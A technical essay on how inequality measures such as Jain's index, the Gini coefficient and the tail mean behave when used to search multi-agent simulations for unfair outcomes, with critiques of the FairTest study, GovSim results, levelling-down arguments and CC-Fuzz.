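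A threshold that works for a small group doesn't carry over to a large one. When one of three agents gets nothing, Jain's index is 0.67, and Wang and Xie use this value as the failure threshold in a three-agent foraging game. In a population of 100, the index doesn't fall to 0.67 until 33 agents get nothing. It is safer to decide how many victims count as a failure and recalculate the threshold for each population size. The Gini coefficient also depends on which version of the formula is used. With one victim among five agents, it is 0.20 with n in the denominator and 0.25 with n − 1.

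### Windfalls that harm nobody

A falsifier that searches for inequality will select case D, where no agent has lost anything. It would have to starve 49 agents to reach the same Gini coefficient, and 96 to reach the same value of Jain's index.

Much smaller windfalls can also change both indices about as much as starvation does. If one agent in a hundred gets 20 while the rest keep 10, the change is about the same size as if that agent had got nothing. To match the effect of the five victims in case B, one agent's score has to rise from 10 to about 63 for the Gini coefficient and to about 34 for Jain's index. In many simulations, a single score that high is probably easier to produce than five starving agents.

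Jain's index was designed to work this way. Jain and colleagues prove that giving one user a small extra amount lowers the index if that user already has more than the sum of the squared scores divided by the sum of the scores. They argue that other users may be dissatisfied when a favoured user gets more, which is a reasonable concern in a network where everyone pays the same. But a tester who uses the index to look for starvation will also get reports of cases where one user gained and nobody lost anything.

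The Gini coefficient responds less to extreme windfalls than Jain's index does. *Beware the Gini Index!* (2021) criticises it for this, using the Pareto distribution, in which a few agents can hold enormous amounts. With an exponent of 1.5, this distribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.5, the same as the milder exponential distribution. Jain's index is also 0.5 for the exponential distribution, but for this Pareto distribution it falls towards 0 as the population grows. The Gini coefficient's weaker response is a small advantage for a tester who cares about starving agents, though it is a defect for economists studying the very rich.

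Jain and colleagues also suggest a way to score users with different demands, which happens to remove windfalls. Each user's score is the share of its demand that the system meets, capped at 1 because getting more than it asked for doesn't make a user happier. If every agent in the test cases demands 10, all agents in case D score 1 and Jain's index is 1. Cases B and C keep their values of 0.95 and 0.99, so the search would now find starvation instead. Case E still passes because everyone scores 0.2.

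### Shared ruin

GovSim provides real examples of runs like case E. Five agents share a stock of 100 units, such as fish in a lake, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 again. If they take half the stock every month, each agent collects 120 units in a year. If they take everything in the first month, they get 20 each on average and nothing afterwards. Piatti and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, with these averages over three versions of the game and five runs of each:

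| Model | Months survived, out of 12 | Average gain per agent | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 20.0 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 20.0 | 90.7 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 | 20.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3.9 | 31.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 66.0 | 94.4 |

Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Haiku destroyed the resource in the first month of every run, yet their equality scores are within four points of the best model's. Llama-3-8B destroyed it just as fast but scored far lower, because its agents took very unequal amounts. The score measures how evenly the agents split their catch and hardly reflects whether any of the resource was left. Piatti and colleagues report survival and gain alongside equality, so readers of the full table can see the collapse, but a test that used only the equality score would miss it.

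The equality score does fall when one agent exploits the others. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. Equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7, and the average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8. Part of the fall in equality may reflect the newcomer's late start, which gave it three fewer months to harvest.

Shared losses leave the Gini coefficient and Jain's index unchanged only when everyone loses the same proportion, as in case E, where all agents started with 10. If two agents have 9 and 11 and each loses 8, they end up with 1 and 3. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.05 to 0.25, although the gap between them is still 2. A falsifier could therefore find severe shared losses by chance in a population that was unequal to begin with, but it would report the run as inequality.

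### Levelling down

Hall and colleagues accept that inequality indices can help to evaluate how unequal a system is, but warn that optimising them can produce outcomes that are worse for everyone. In their example, two agents bear costs of 1 and 2 under one decision, and costs of 3 each under another. Both agents are better off under the first decision, but its Gini coefficient is 1/6 and the second's is 0, so a designer who minimises the coefficient will choose the second. Jain's index also rates the second as more equal, at 1 compared with 0.9. A falsifier would search for high inequality instead, so it would report the first decision as the failure and pass the second.

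The example resembles a well-known argument in moral philosophy, the *levelling-down objection*. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, directed it at *telic egalitarianism*, the view that inequality is bad in itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others.
2. Then any change that removes the inequality makes the outcome better in at least one respect.
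3. One such change is to bring the better-off down to the level of the worse-off, with no benefit to anyone.
4. So this change would make the outcome better in one respect.

Parfit found this conclusion very hard to accept, and took it as a reason to reject the view that inequality is bad in itself. In the version of the objection that Lang describes in *Levelling down revisited*, only the better-off lose. The example with costs is even harsher, because the worse-off agent's cost also rises, from 2 to 3.

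Moderate egalitarians reply that they care about welfare as well as equality, so they can hold that levelling down removes one bad thing but still makes the outcome worse overall. Parfit (2012) answered that this does not meet the objection, because a moral theory has to be plausible about which facts make an outcome better or worse, as well as in its overall judgment.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the levelling down objection. The objection gets its force from the idea that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody, which Temkin thinks is false. Many people would find it bad if sinners fared better than saints in an afterlife, even if this was worse for nobody. If justice can matter even when nobody is worse off, equality might too.

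Another reply is to give up the claim that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit's *deontic* egalitarians object to inequality only where it is unjust, which depends on how it came about. A welfare vector does not contain that information, so an agent that starves because a rival blocks its messages has the same score as one whose battery died. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit also described the *Priority View*, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone who holds this view has no reason to welcome levelling down, since it benefits nobody.

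I think the moderate reply is good enough for a tester. Parfit's answer to it concerns whether levelling down is an improvement in *any* respect, which a tester does not have to settle. The tester needs to ensure that a run in which everyone is worse off does not pass, and can do so by checking a second metric alongside the index or by using a single formula that discounts the mean by the Gini coefficient.

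### Units, zero and negative scores

Shared ruin (case E) passes because Jain and colleagues deliberately designed their index to give the same result in any unit. They required this because variance changes with the unit. If three users get 1, 3 and 5 dollars, the variance of their shares is 4, and in cents it is 40,000. Jain's index is 0.77 in both. But every score falls to a fifth of its value whether the tester switches to a unit five times larger or every agent loses 80% of what it had, so no index that ignores units can distinguish case E from the starting state.

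If everyone loses everything, both formulas divide zero by zero, and the result depends on how the programmer handled that case. If the program returns 0 for the Gini coefficient, the starvation of the whole population would count as perfect equality.

Both indices depend on the choice of zero, though not on the choice of unit. If a tester adds 100 points to every score in case B, the Gini coefficient drops from 0.05 to about 0.0045, although the gaps between agents stay the same. Both indices therefore require a shared zero line, the third of the comparisons that List defined.

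Negative scores cause worse problems, and they arise when a tester negates measured delays or costs. Jain and colleagues required scores of zero or more, but their formula still produces a plausible number for negative scores because squaring removes the minus signs. The scores (1, 1, 10) have a Jain's index of 144/306, or 0.47, and so do (−1, −1, −10). The first set could be profits, with one agent earning ten times as much as each of the others, and the second could be negated delays, with one agent waiting ten times as long. A falsifier that minimises Jain's index would therefore rate these two outcomes equally, although only the second has a victim.

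The Gini formula above gives 0.5 for the positive scores and −0.5 for the negative ones. *Study of the Wealth Inequality in the Minority Game*, which examines a game where players win by choosing the less popular option, uses a formula based on each player's share of the total, which is equivalent for positive scores. A negative score divided by a negative total is positive, so this formula gives 0.5 in both cases and, like Jain's index, does not distinguish the winner from the victim.

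When some scores are positive and others negative, the indices can also leave their normal range. Two agents with scores of −4 and 5 have a total of 1 and a Gini coefficient of 4.5. The coefficient grows without limit as the total approaches zero, and *Beware the Gini Index!* notes that it no longer applies when the total is zero. Jain's index is 0 for any two agents whose scores cancel out, even if the scores are −0.1 and 0.1. A falsifier using these indices would favour runs in which gains and losses nearly cancel, whether or not anyone had suffered much. This could happen in the games that Wei and colleagues use, because a punished agent loses 50 points while an apple earns 1, and their untrained agents punished each other so often that total returns were negative.

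The minority-game study uses Chen and colleagues' modified Gini coefficient, which can handle a mix of positive and negative scores. It equals the original when all scores have the same sign, so it still doesn't distinguish one victim among negative scores from one winner among positive ones.

A tester can instead turn delays into positive scores by subtracting them from a time limit, but the result then depends on the limit chosen. For delays of 1, 1 and 10 minutes, Jain's index is 0.67 with a limit of 10 minutes, 0.93 with a limit of 20 and 0.998 with a limit of 100. The limit should therefore be the delay at which the service becomes worthless to the agent. If an answer is useless after 10 minutes, the agent that waits 10 minutes scores 0, and the index of 0.67 correctly reflects that one agent in three got nothing.

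## An experiment: searching for unfair outcomes with Jain's index

FairTest, which Wang and Xie published in September 2026, is a falsifier that searches for low values of Jain's index. It tests teams of three agents that have already learned to play a simple game. The welfare vector holds each agent's total reward over one *episode*, a single play of the game.

Training such a team usually means maximising its *team return*, the sum of the agents' rewards. Wang and Xie point out that a high return can hide a neglected agent, such as a service robot that stands idle while the rest of the fleet completes every request. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021) saw something similar when they trained three pursuers to catch an evader and rewarded all three for any capture. Two pursuers learned to drive the evader towards the third, which made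 most of the captures.

It is less clear that this harmed anyone, since all three received the same reward. Grupen and colleagues then made the pursuers share one policy. This spread the captures evenly, but pursuers slower than about 0.9 times the evader's speed caught it much less often than before. This suggests that an agent that looks neglected may be doing a job the team needs.

### How FairTest searches

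FairTest is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of episodes, produces variants of them and lets the best ones survive. A search has three rounds. Each round starts with 7,500 episodes played by the trained team, of which a filter keeps 1,500, and three generations of variants follow. FairTest makes variants in two ways:

- *Mutation* returns the game to a random step of an earlier episode, changes the agents' positions and velocities, and lets the team play on from there.
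- *Crossover* cuts two episodes at a step where the team was in a similar situation and joins the start of one to the end of the other. The joined episode may be impossible in the actual game, so FairTest checks it by running it after the search.

The search chooses survivors using three scores, all of which it tries to lower. They are Jain's index of the three agents' rewards, the predicted probability that the episode is fair, and a measure of how confident the agents were in their decisions. To measure confidence, FairTest turns the agent's value estimates for the actions at each decision into probabilities and adds up their squares. With five possible actions, the sum is 1 for an agent that is certain and 0.2 for one that is indifferent among all five. A low average means that a small disturbance could easily have changed what the agents did in that episode.

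A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, makes the prediction. Wang and Xie trained it before the search on episodes they had labelled fair or unfair using Jain's index. Its inputs are a coarse summary of the situations the agents met and several statistics of their rewards, including each agent's total, the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

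The filter, which Wang and Xie call *prioritization*, uses only the prediction and the confidence score. It first finds the candidates that no other candidate beats by scoring at least as low on both and lower on one. It then adds or removes candidates to reach 1,500, favouring those whose scores are unlike their neighbours'. FairTest applies the filter to the starting pool and to each generation of variants. Any episode FairTest has run counts as a failure if its Jain's index is at or below the threshold, even if the filter discards it.

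### Failures found in three games

Wang and Xie tested FairTest on three games:

- In *navigation*, three agents spread out to cover three landmarks. The failure threshold is 0.80.
- In *foraging*, agents with skill levels of 1, 1 and 2 collect three food items on a grid. An item can require the combined levels of several agents. The threshold is 0.67.
- In *pursuit*, three predators chase one prey. The threshold is 0.80.

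They trained a team for each game with each of two algorithms, IQL and QMIX. In IQL, every agent learns separately. QMIX trains the agents together by combining their value estimates into one for the whole team.

The experiment compared FairTest with four other methods. Random testing plays episodes from random starting positions with some randomness in the agents' actions. GMT generates unfamiliar starting positions, and MASTest disturbs the agents' actions to find varied team behaviour. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), introduced the fourth method, STARLA, a genetic search for testing single agents. Each method had a stated budget of 18,000 episodes per search, and Wang and Xie repeated every search ten times. The table gives the average number of failures.

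| Game and algorithm | Random | GMT | MASTest | STARLA | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, IQL | 84.3 | 546.4 | 1.0 | 38.5 | 1,126.5 |
| Navigation, QMIX | 96.2 | 736.0 | 34.8 | 44.3 | 1,055.1 |
| Foraging, IQL | 4,701.6 | 6,575.6 | 4,322.6 | 2,304.0 | 20,592.0 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707.2 | 6,369.3 | 4,040.2 | 1,555.3 | 19,402.6 |
| Pursuit, IQL | 883.4 | 498.6 | 49.5 | 202.4 | 4,523.4 |
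| Pursuit, QMIX | 433.4 | 272.9 | 47.0 | 238.3 | 1,930.5 |

FairTest found the most failures in every row, on average 221% more than the best competitor. In pursuit, that competitor was random testing.

STARLA did worse than random testing in all six rows, although FairTest borrows much of STARLA's design. One of STARLA's original objectives is a low total reward. Wang and Xie do not describe how they adapted STARLA, but if they kept that objective, its poor results are to be expected, because a search for low totals favors episodes in which all three agents do badly, and those episodes score as fair on Jain's index.

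Many of the failures a method finds may be nearly identical, so Wang and Xie also divided each game's possible states into a grid and measured the share of cells that the failing episodes passed through. In pursuit, FairTest covered 89% of the cells with IQL and 82% with QMIX, compared with 57% and 45% for random testing. GMT covered more than FairTest in three of the six rows. The difference was at most two percentage points in foraging, but in navigation with QMIX, GMT's 736 failures covered 53% of the cells, while FairTest's 1,055 covered 44%. Wang and Xie do not think GMT's wider coverage makes it more effective, though a tester who wants to learn about different weaknesses might reasonably prefer GMT.

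### How much Jain's index guided the search

Wang and Xie tested which parts of FairTest mattered by comparing the full search with reduced versions of it, using only the pursuit game.

| Version of the search | Failures, IQL | Failures, QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| No score guides the search | 907.9 | 441.1 |
| Jain's index only | 942.3 | 459.2 |
| Predicted fairness only | 1,018.2 | 446.3 |
| Confidence only | 951.4 | 454.5 |
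| All three scores | 1,046.1 | 469.1 |
| All three scores and prioritization | 4,523.4 | 1,930.5 |

Jain's index alone raised the number of failures by about 4% with either algorithm. This increase is probably not due to chance, since the standard deviation between searches using all three scores was only 28 failures for IQL and 11 for QMIX. But it is much smaller than the effect of prioritization, which more than quadrupled the count.

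The index can still help find unequal episodes, because prioritization relies on a close substitute for it. Jain's index equals 1/(1 + c²), where c is the coefficient of variation, and c is one of the predictor's inputs. The predictor therefore receives a slightly rounded version of the number that determined its training labels. Adding the reward statistics raised the probability that the predictor would rank a random fair episode above a random unfair one from 0.882 to 0.997 with IQL, and from 0.852 to 0.955 with QMIX. Wang and Xie acknowledge that the index's definition makes this gain expected.

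The rewards are also known only after an episode has been played. FairTest plays all 7,500 candidates in the starting pool before filtering them, so at that stage it could filter on the measured index directly. Wang and Xie did not try this, or test the filter with only one of its two scores. Their results show that selecting a small part of a large pool helps a great deal, but not whether the learned predictor is necessary.

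The index seems to guide the search poorly when it only influences which episodes the search varies next. One likely reason is that a low index reflects how an episode ended, but not which change would make another episode end the same way. A minimum would have the same limitation if the tester computed it only at the end of an episode.

### More failures than the budget allows

In foraging, FairTest reports 20,592 failures with IQL and 19,403 with QMIX, from a budget of 18,000 episodes. Since each failure is supposed to be an episode that FairTest actually ran, it must have run more than 18,000. The three starting pools of 7,500 episodes already total 22,500. FairTest also replays the 1,500 episodes it keeps in each round to record more detail, which brings the total to 27,000, not counting any mutated episodes.

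The budget seems to count only the episodes that pass the filter. FairTest keeps 1,500 at the start of each round and 1,500 after each of three generations, exactly 18,000 in total over three rounds. Another of Wang and Xie's experiments supports this reading. They cut the number kept from 1,500 to 375, which would shrink a budget counted this way to 4,500. With IQL, the number of failures fell only to 19,443 in foraging, hardly changed in pursuit, and rose from 1,126.5 to 1,615.9 in navigation.

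If the competitors ran only 18,000 episodes each, the comparison favours FairTest, which runs more. The extra episodes probably don't explain its whole lead over random testing, because at the rates in the table random testing would need about 79,000 episodes to match FairTest in foraging with IQL and about 240,000 in navigation. The lead over GMT is less secure, because in navigation with QMIX GMT would need only about 26,000 episodes to match FairTest, which runs 27,000 in addition to its mutated episodes.

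The same doubt applies to the fourfold gain from prioritization. Wang and Xie state that the searches with and without it ran the same number of episodes. But the unguided search found almost exactly as many failures as random testing found in 18,000 episodes, and it is hard to see how the search with a filter could have run so few. At the random-testing rate, 22,500 extra episodes would yield about 1,100 failures in pursuit with IQL. The filter added about 3,500, so extra episodes probably explain only part of the gain.

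Zolfagharian and colleagues handled this more carefully when they tested STARLA. They reported comparisons with and without the initial random episodes in the budget. With them included, STARLA found 25% more faulty episodes than random testing in a game of balancing a pole on a cart, and 11% more in a game of driving a weak car up a hill.

Mutation can also inflate the count of failures, because it leaves everything before the chosen step unchanged. If the agents pick up no food after that step in either the old episode or the new one, both episodes end with the same rewards, so a single unequal foraging episode can produce many failures. The replayed episodes could also add duplicates, and Wang and Xie do not say whether they removed them.

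### What a failure means in each game

Wang and Xie looked at how Jain's index was distributed over random episodes of the trained teams, and set the thresholds so that episodes below them were clearly unfair but not too common. This is good enough for comparing search methods, since the same threshold applies to all of them, but an episode just below the threshold did not necessarily harm anybody. If two of three agents have equal positive rewards, an index of 0.80 means that the third has either about a fifth of what each of the others has or about 2.6 times as much.

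The foraging threshold of 0.67 has a clearer meaning, because the index is at or below 0.67 in any episode where an agent gets nothing. An episode where the agents receive 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 of the reward also falls in this range, even though every agent gets something.

Such failures were common in foraging even without a search. Random testing found them in about 4,700 of 18,000 episodes, or 26%. The rules of the game explain much of this. According to *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), agents earn a reward only for picking up food. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a two-player version, explains that agents who take part in a pickup split its reward in proportion to their levels. An agent that never takes part gets zero. If each of three items went to one agent at random, some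 agent would get nothing in 78% of episodes. Shared pickups make this less frequent, but it is still common enough that finding it hardly requires a falsifier.

The agent that loses out might also differ from run to run. *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares agents' *expected* rewards, so a system that treats everyone alike over many runs can pass even if each run is lopsided. FairTest would report each of those runs as a failure. Wang and Xie do not report how often the same agent came last, so readers cannot tell bad luck in a short game from lasting neglect.

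In pursuit, a predator's reward at each step is minus its distance from the prey, so Jain's index cannot distinguish a predator that falls behind from one that does unusually well. If the predators' totals are −10, −10 and −27, the index is 0.79 and the episode fails because the third predator lagged behind. Totals of −10, −10 and −2 also give 0.79, but because the third stayed close to the prey. Totals of −1, −1 and −3 fail at 0.76, while totals of −30 each pass with an index of 1, even though every predator did worse. Wang and Xie describe the failures as cases of a predator left behind, but their count would include all three failing episodes.

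The choice of reward created this problem. In the standard version of the game, from the software library PettingZoo, every predator receives 10 points whenever any of them touches the prey, so all three totals are equal and Jain's index could never show a difference. Wang and Xie's distance reward gives the predators different scores, but distance is a questionable measure of welfare. A predator that stays far from the prey may be blocking its escape, as in the teams that Grupen and colleagues trained.

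Wang and Xie don't give their reward formula for navigation. The standard version, PettingZoo's *Simple Spread*, gives equal weight to a shared penalty for the distance between each landmark and its nearest agent and a penalty for each agent's own collisions. If they used this formula, the agents' totals differ only because of collisions. An agent that stood idle while the others covered the landmarks would get the same shared reward as they did, so the search would miss the kind of neglect in the service-robot example.

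### Whether the team return stayed high

Wang and Xie argue for testing fairness because a high team return can hide a neglected agent. They do not report the team return in the failing episodes, so they do not show that FairTest finds such cases. They treat the size of the rewards as a separate question, noting that rewards of 3, 1 and 2 have the same Jain's index as 6, 2 and 4.

In pursuit, many of the failures probably show up in the team return. If two predators have totals of −10 each, the team return is −30 when the third keeps up and −47 when it lags with −27. An operator who watched only the team return would notice that something had gone wrong. In foraging, an episode in which one agent collects the team's only item has an index of 0.33, so it counts as a serious fairness failure even though the whole team did badly.

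Some of the foraging failures could well be hidden by the team's return. Rewards add up to 1 whenever the team collects all the food, so a team in which two agents take everything has the same return as one in which all three share. FairTest records every agent's reward, so adding up the three rewards for each failure would show how many of the 20,592 had a return of 1.

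## The tail mean and other measures between the average and the minimum

The *tail mean* is the average welfare of the worst-off fraction of agents, for example the worst-off 5%. Because it uses only the lowest scores, a falsifier that searches for a low tail mean avoids runs in which one agent did unusually well and nobody lost anything. A falsifier that searches for a low Jain's index can return such runs.

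To compute it, the tester sorts the welfare vector from lowest to highest, w₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ w₍ₙ₎, and chooses a *tail fraction* q. The tail then contains k = qn agents, and the tail mean is

T(w) = (w₍₁₎ + w₍₂₎ + … + w₍ₖ₎) / k.

The tail mean equals the ordinary mean when the tail fraction is 100% and the minimum when the tail is a single agent. Finance calls the same measure conditional value at risk (CVaR) and uses it to average the largest losses instead of the lowest scores. The table gives the tail mean for each of the five test cases at four tail widths.

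| Case | 1% (one agent) | 5% | 10% | 100% (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone loses 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B: five agents lose everything | 0 | 0 | 5.25 | 9.975 |
| C: one agent loses everything | 0 | 8.08 | 9.09 | 9.999 |
| D: one agent gains 990 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 19.9 |
| E: everyone loses 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 5% tail mean separates B from C, which the minimum cannot do, and is unaffected by the windfall in D. But it rates C as only slightly worse than A. With a failure threshold of 5, the 1% tail flags B, C and E, the 5% tail flags B and E, and the 10% tail flags only E.

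### The difference from a quantile

A *quantile* marks the edge of the tail. With 100 agents, the 5% quantile is the score of the fifth-worst agent and does not depend on how far below it the other four fall. The quantile is 9 whether the five lowest scores are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9 or 8.9, 8.9, 8.9, 8.9 and 9, but the tail mean is 1.8 for the first set and 8.92 for the second. In case C the fifth-worst agent has 10.1, so the quantile is higher than before the harm.

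The tail mean and the quantile are easy to confuse in code, because a common definition of the tail mean relies on the quantile. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) and *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2023) both define the tail mean for losses as the expected loss among all cases at or above the quantile. This definition works for losses that vary smoothly but can fail when many agents have the same score. In case B, it puts the 5% quantile at 10.5, the score of the 95 unharmed agents. No agent scores higher, so all 100 agents are at or below the quantile and count as the tail, and the program returns 9.975, the plain mean.

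Papadaki and colleagues also give a second formula, which handles ties correctly. For welfare scores it becomes

T(w) = the largest value, over all c, of c − (1/qn) · Σᵢ max(0, c − wᵢ).

The sum adds up how far each agent falls short of c. In case B with c = 10.5, five agents fall short by 10.5 each, so the result is 10.5 − 52.5/5 = 0, as it should be. This version also works if qn isn't a whole number.

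### How wide the tail should be

Suppose m agents get nothing and everyone else has a. If the tail has at most m places, the tail mean is 0. If it has more, the remaining places go to unharmed agents, and the tail mean is

a · (1 − m/k).

A tail wider than the harmed group dilutes harm as the ordinary mean does, with k in place of n. The tail mean falls below a failure threshold θ only if m is greater than k(1 − θ/a). With a = 10 and θ = 5, more than half of the tail has to starve. Raising the threshold to 9 lowers the requirement to more than a tenth, but then a small loss that everyone shares, as in case A, puts the run right at the threshold.

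Gains can also offset losses within the tail, but only to a limited extent, because an agent that gains enough leaves the tail and its further gains don't count.

The tail should therefore be no wider than the smallest harmed group that the tester wants to detect. If that group is a single agent, the tail mean equals the minimum and is just as sensitive to noise. In the harmless population from earlier, where scores vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the 5% tail mean is about 8.0 with 100 agents and 7.9 with 10,000, whereas the expected minimum drops from 7.5 to 6.1. A tester can therefore keep the same threshold on the tail mean as the system grows.

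But this stability makes a single victim harder to detect in a large population. With 100 agents, one starved agent lowers the 5% tail mean from about 8.0 to 6.3, which is easy to see. With 10,000 agents, the tail contains 500 agents, and one starved agent lowers its mean by less than 0.02. Fixing the tail at five agents instead of 5% would keep a single victim visible, but the tail mean would then tend to fall as the population grows, much as the minimum does. A tester who doesn't know how many agents might be harmed can compute the tail mean at several widths, since they all use the same sorted list.

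### What a falsifier finds with the tail mean

The tail mean reduces masking because every agent in the tail affects the score. In the earlier example, one agent with a poor connection always scores 3, and a disturbance lowers another agent's score from 10 to 4. The 5% tail mean falls from 8.6 to 7.4, so the falsifier gets credit for the disturbance and can build on it. If five agents had poor connections, they would fill the tail and mask the drop in a sixth agent's score.

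Within the tail, one large loss lowers the tail mean as much as several small ones with the same total, so a falsifier that minimizes it has no reason to favor either. If 100 agents start with 10 each, the 5% tail mean falls to 8 whether one agent loses everything or five agents lose 2 each. Smaller losses are often easier to produce, so the search may settle on a mild loss for five agents and never find the scenario in which one starves.

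Harm outside the tail is invisible. In case B the tail mean is already 0, and it would still be 0 if the other 95 agents fell from 10.5 to 0.01. Papadaki and colleagues describe the same weakness in training. They want to train a shared model, for example a diagnostic model for several hospitals, so that it works well for the patients it serves worst. A model trained only on the tail may do needlessly badly for everyone else, so they give a share ε of the weight to the ordinary mean:

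(1 − ε) · T(w) + ε · mean(w).

With ε = 0.1 and a 5% tail, case B scores about 1.0. If the other 95 agents then fell to 1, the score would drop to about 0.1, so the falsifier would still have a lower score to find. Adding the mean also lets windfalls affect the score again, and D rises from 10 to about 11. This matters little here because the falsifier searches for low scores.

### CC-Fuzz and the worst fifth of a run

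The vector can list periods of time instead of agents. *CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to search for weaknesses in congestion control algorithms like those that Arun and colleagues tested. In one mode, the search varies when the link can carry packets but fixes the total number of packets it can carry, so the search cannot make a sender fail just by cutting capacity. In the other, it keeps the link's speed constant and varies the competing traffic.

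CC-Fuzz looks for low throughput by dividing each run into time windows and averaging the throughput of the worst 20%. Ray and Seshan chose this over total throughput because minimising the total selects for scenarios where the trouble starts early, which makes the results less varied. For example, a sender that transmits at 12 megabits per second and then stalls permanently averages 2.4 if it stalls a fifth of the way through the run and 8.4 if it stalls after seven tenths. The same fault may cause both stalls, and the worst 20% of windows average 0 in both runs.

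The search soon found scenarios in which a simulated version of BBR stalled permanently. BBR bases its sending rate on the highest speed it has measured in its last ten rounds of probing. After certain packet losses, it resends packets whose acknowledgements are already on their way. This disrupts its timing of the rounds and makes its speed measurements too low. Once the last correct measurement has expired, BBR slows down, which can lead to even lower measurements. Ray and Seshan tried a small change to how BBR reacts after a timeout, which prevented the permanent stall but slightly reduced throughput.

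The search also found a bug in the simulator's version of Cubic that the real Linux version does not have. Against Reno, it rediscovered a known attack: short bursts of traffic cause the same packet to be lost each time the sender resends it, so the sender waits longer and longer between retries.

Another test replaced the tail mean with a quantile and searched for scenarios with a high 10th-percentile delay. Nine tenths of the measured delays are at least that long, so a few extreme delays don't raise the score, and a scenario has to keep delays high for most of the run. The search found scenarios that filled the queue just before BBR started, so BBR never measured how short the round trip could be.

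Most of CC-Fuzz's scenarios end up triggering whichever fault is easiest to trigger, a limitation that would also affect a search for starving agents. Ray and Seshan suggest fixing that fault and searching again, or subtracting points from scenarios that trigger it. They also planned to favour scenarios in which at least a few other algorithms perform well, since a scenario in which every algorithm performs badly is little help in judging any one of them.

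CC-Fuzz takes the tail over time, so it tests whether one sender has bad periods and would not show that one sender starves while another thrives. To detect that, the tester needs to score each agent, which could be done by averaging the agent's worst windows, and then take the tail over the agents. Averaging over agents first can hide the harm to one agent. Al Maruf and colleagues do this in their learning method, which averages the agents' costs and then takes the tail over possible outcomes. By that measure, a system that always ended in case C would look healthy even in its worst outcome.

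### Tails over groups

Sometimes the auditor cares about groups, such as customers of a certain age in a certain region. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studies how many people an auditor has to sample to find out whether a model treats some groups differently. Each combination of attributes forms a group, so ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 groups. A group's *gap* is the difference between its rate of some outcome, such as loan approval, and the average rate. The auditor can measure the largest gap or the average gap in the worst-treated fraction of groups.

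To test the largest gap, the auditor needs a sample that grows in proportion to the number of groups, because the one mistreated group could be any of them. A random sample that grows with the square root of the number of groups is enough to test a tail that contains a fixed fraction of them. If the auditor can choose which groups to sample, and no group makes up much of the total, the required sample size does not depend on the number of groups.

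The auditor can skip most groups because the test is designed to detect a problem that affects a fixed fraction of them. The auditor picks some groups at random and samples two people from each. If outcomes are coded as 0 or 1, the product of the two people's outcomes is, on average, the square of their group's rate. Averaging these products and subtracting the square of the overall rate estimates the variance in rates between groups. If the worst tenth of the groups have an average gap of ε, this variance is at least ε²/10. The test raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds ε²/20.

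Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 1,024 equally common groups. A randomly chosen fifth of the groups had a rate of 5%, and the rest had 50%. With only 100 samples, the test was almost always right. No other method they tried did as well, even with 1,500 samples.

A fifth of the groups is a lot, though. A hundred samples cover about 50 groups, so if only one group were mistreated, the auditor would have about a 5% chance of sampling it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the method could overlook rare groups. They also calculate the maximum number of groups an auditor could handle with 50,000 random samples if a gap of 0.1 counts as a failure and the test only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. The limit is about 200,000 groups for the largest gap and about 38 million for the worst tenth, though a test might not be able to reach the 38 million.

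Their gaps ignore direction, so a group that does unusually well counts as much as one that does badly. If all groups do equally badly, every gap is zero. A welfare tester would therefore do better to average the worst-off groups' scores rather than their gaps. The number of samples needed matters less in simulation, where the tester can usually record every agent. It matters again if each score takes many runs to estimate or has to come from a survey of real users.

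When every agent has a score, the tail mean sets a lower limit on the average score of groups that nobody has identified. No group of five or more agents can have an average below the mean of the five lowest scores. The 5% tail mean of 100 agents is therefore the lowest average among all groups of five or more, including the roughly 75 million groups of exactly five. Papadaki and colleagues use this property because hospitals often have no reliable records of attributes such as race or religion. The limit doesn't apply to smaller groups, and because it concerns only averages, one member of a group can starve even when the group's average is acceptable.

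### The mean discounted by the Gini coefficient

Other measures use every agent's score but give more weight to the worse-off. One of them lowers the mean in proportion to inequality:

mean(w) · (1 − G(w)).

Hall and colleagues give a version of this measure for costs. Unlike the Gini coefficient alone, it does not reward levelling down. In their earlier example, costs of 1 and 2 give a discounted score of 1.75 and costs of 3 each give 3, so the measure correctly ranks the lower costs as better. The discounted mean also detects shared ruin, since E scores 2.

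But it scores B at 9.48 and A at 9, so it still ranks the case with five starved agents as milder than the one where everyone loses a single point. Written as a weighted sum of the sorted scores of 100 agents, the measure gives the worst-off agent a weight of 1.99%, the next 1.97%, and so on down to 0.01% for the best-off. The ordinary mean gives each agent a weight of 1%, so starvation counts at most about twice as much as it does there. A 5% tail mean gives each of the five worst-off agents a weight of 20%. The Gini discount can't be made much stronger, because the score would then fall whenever the best-off agent gained something.

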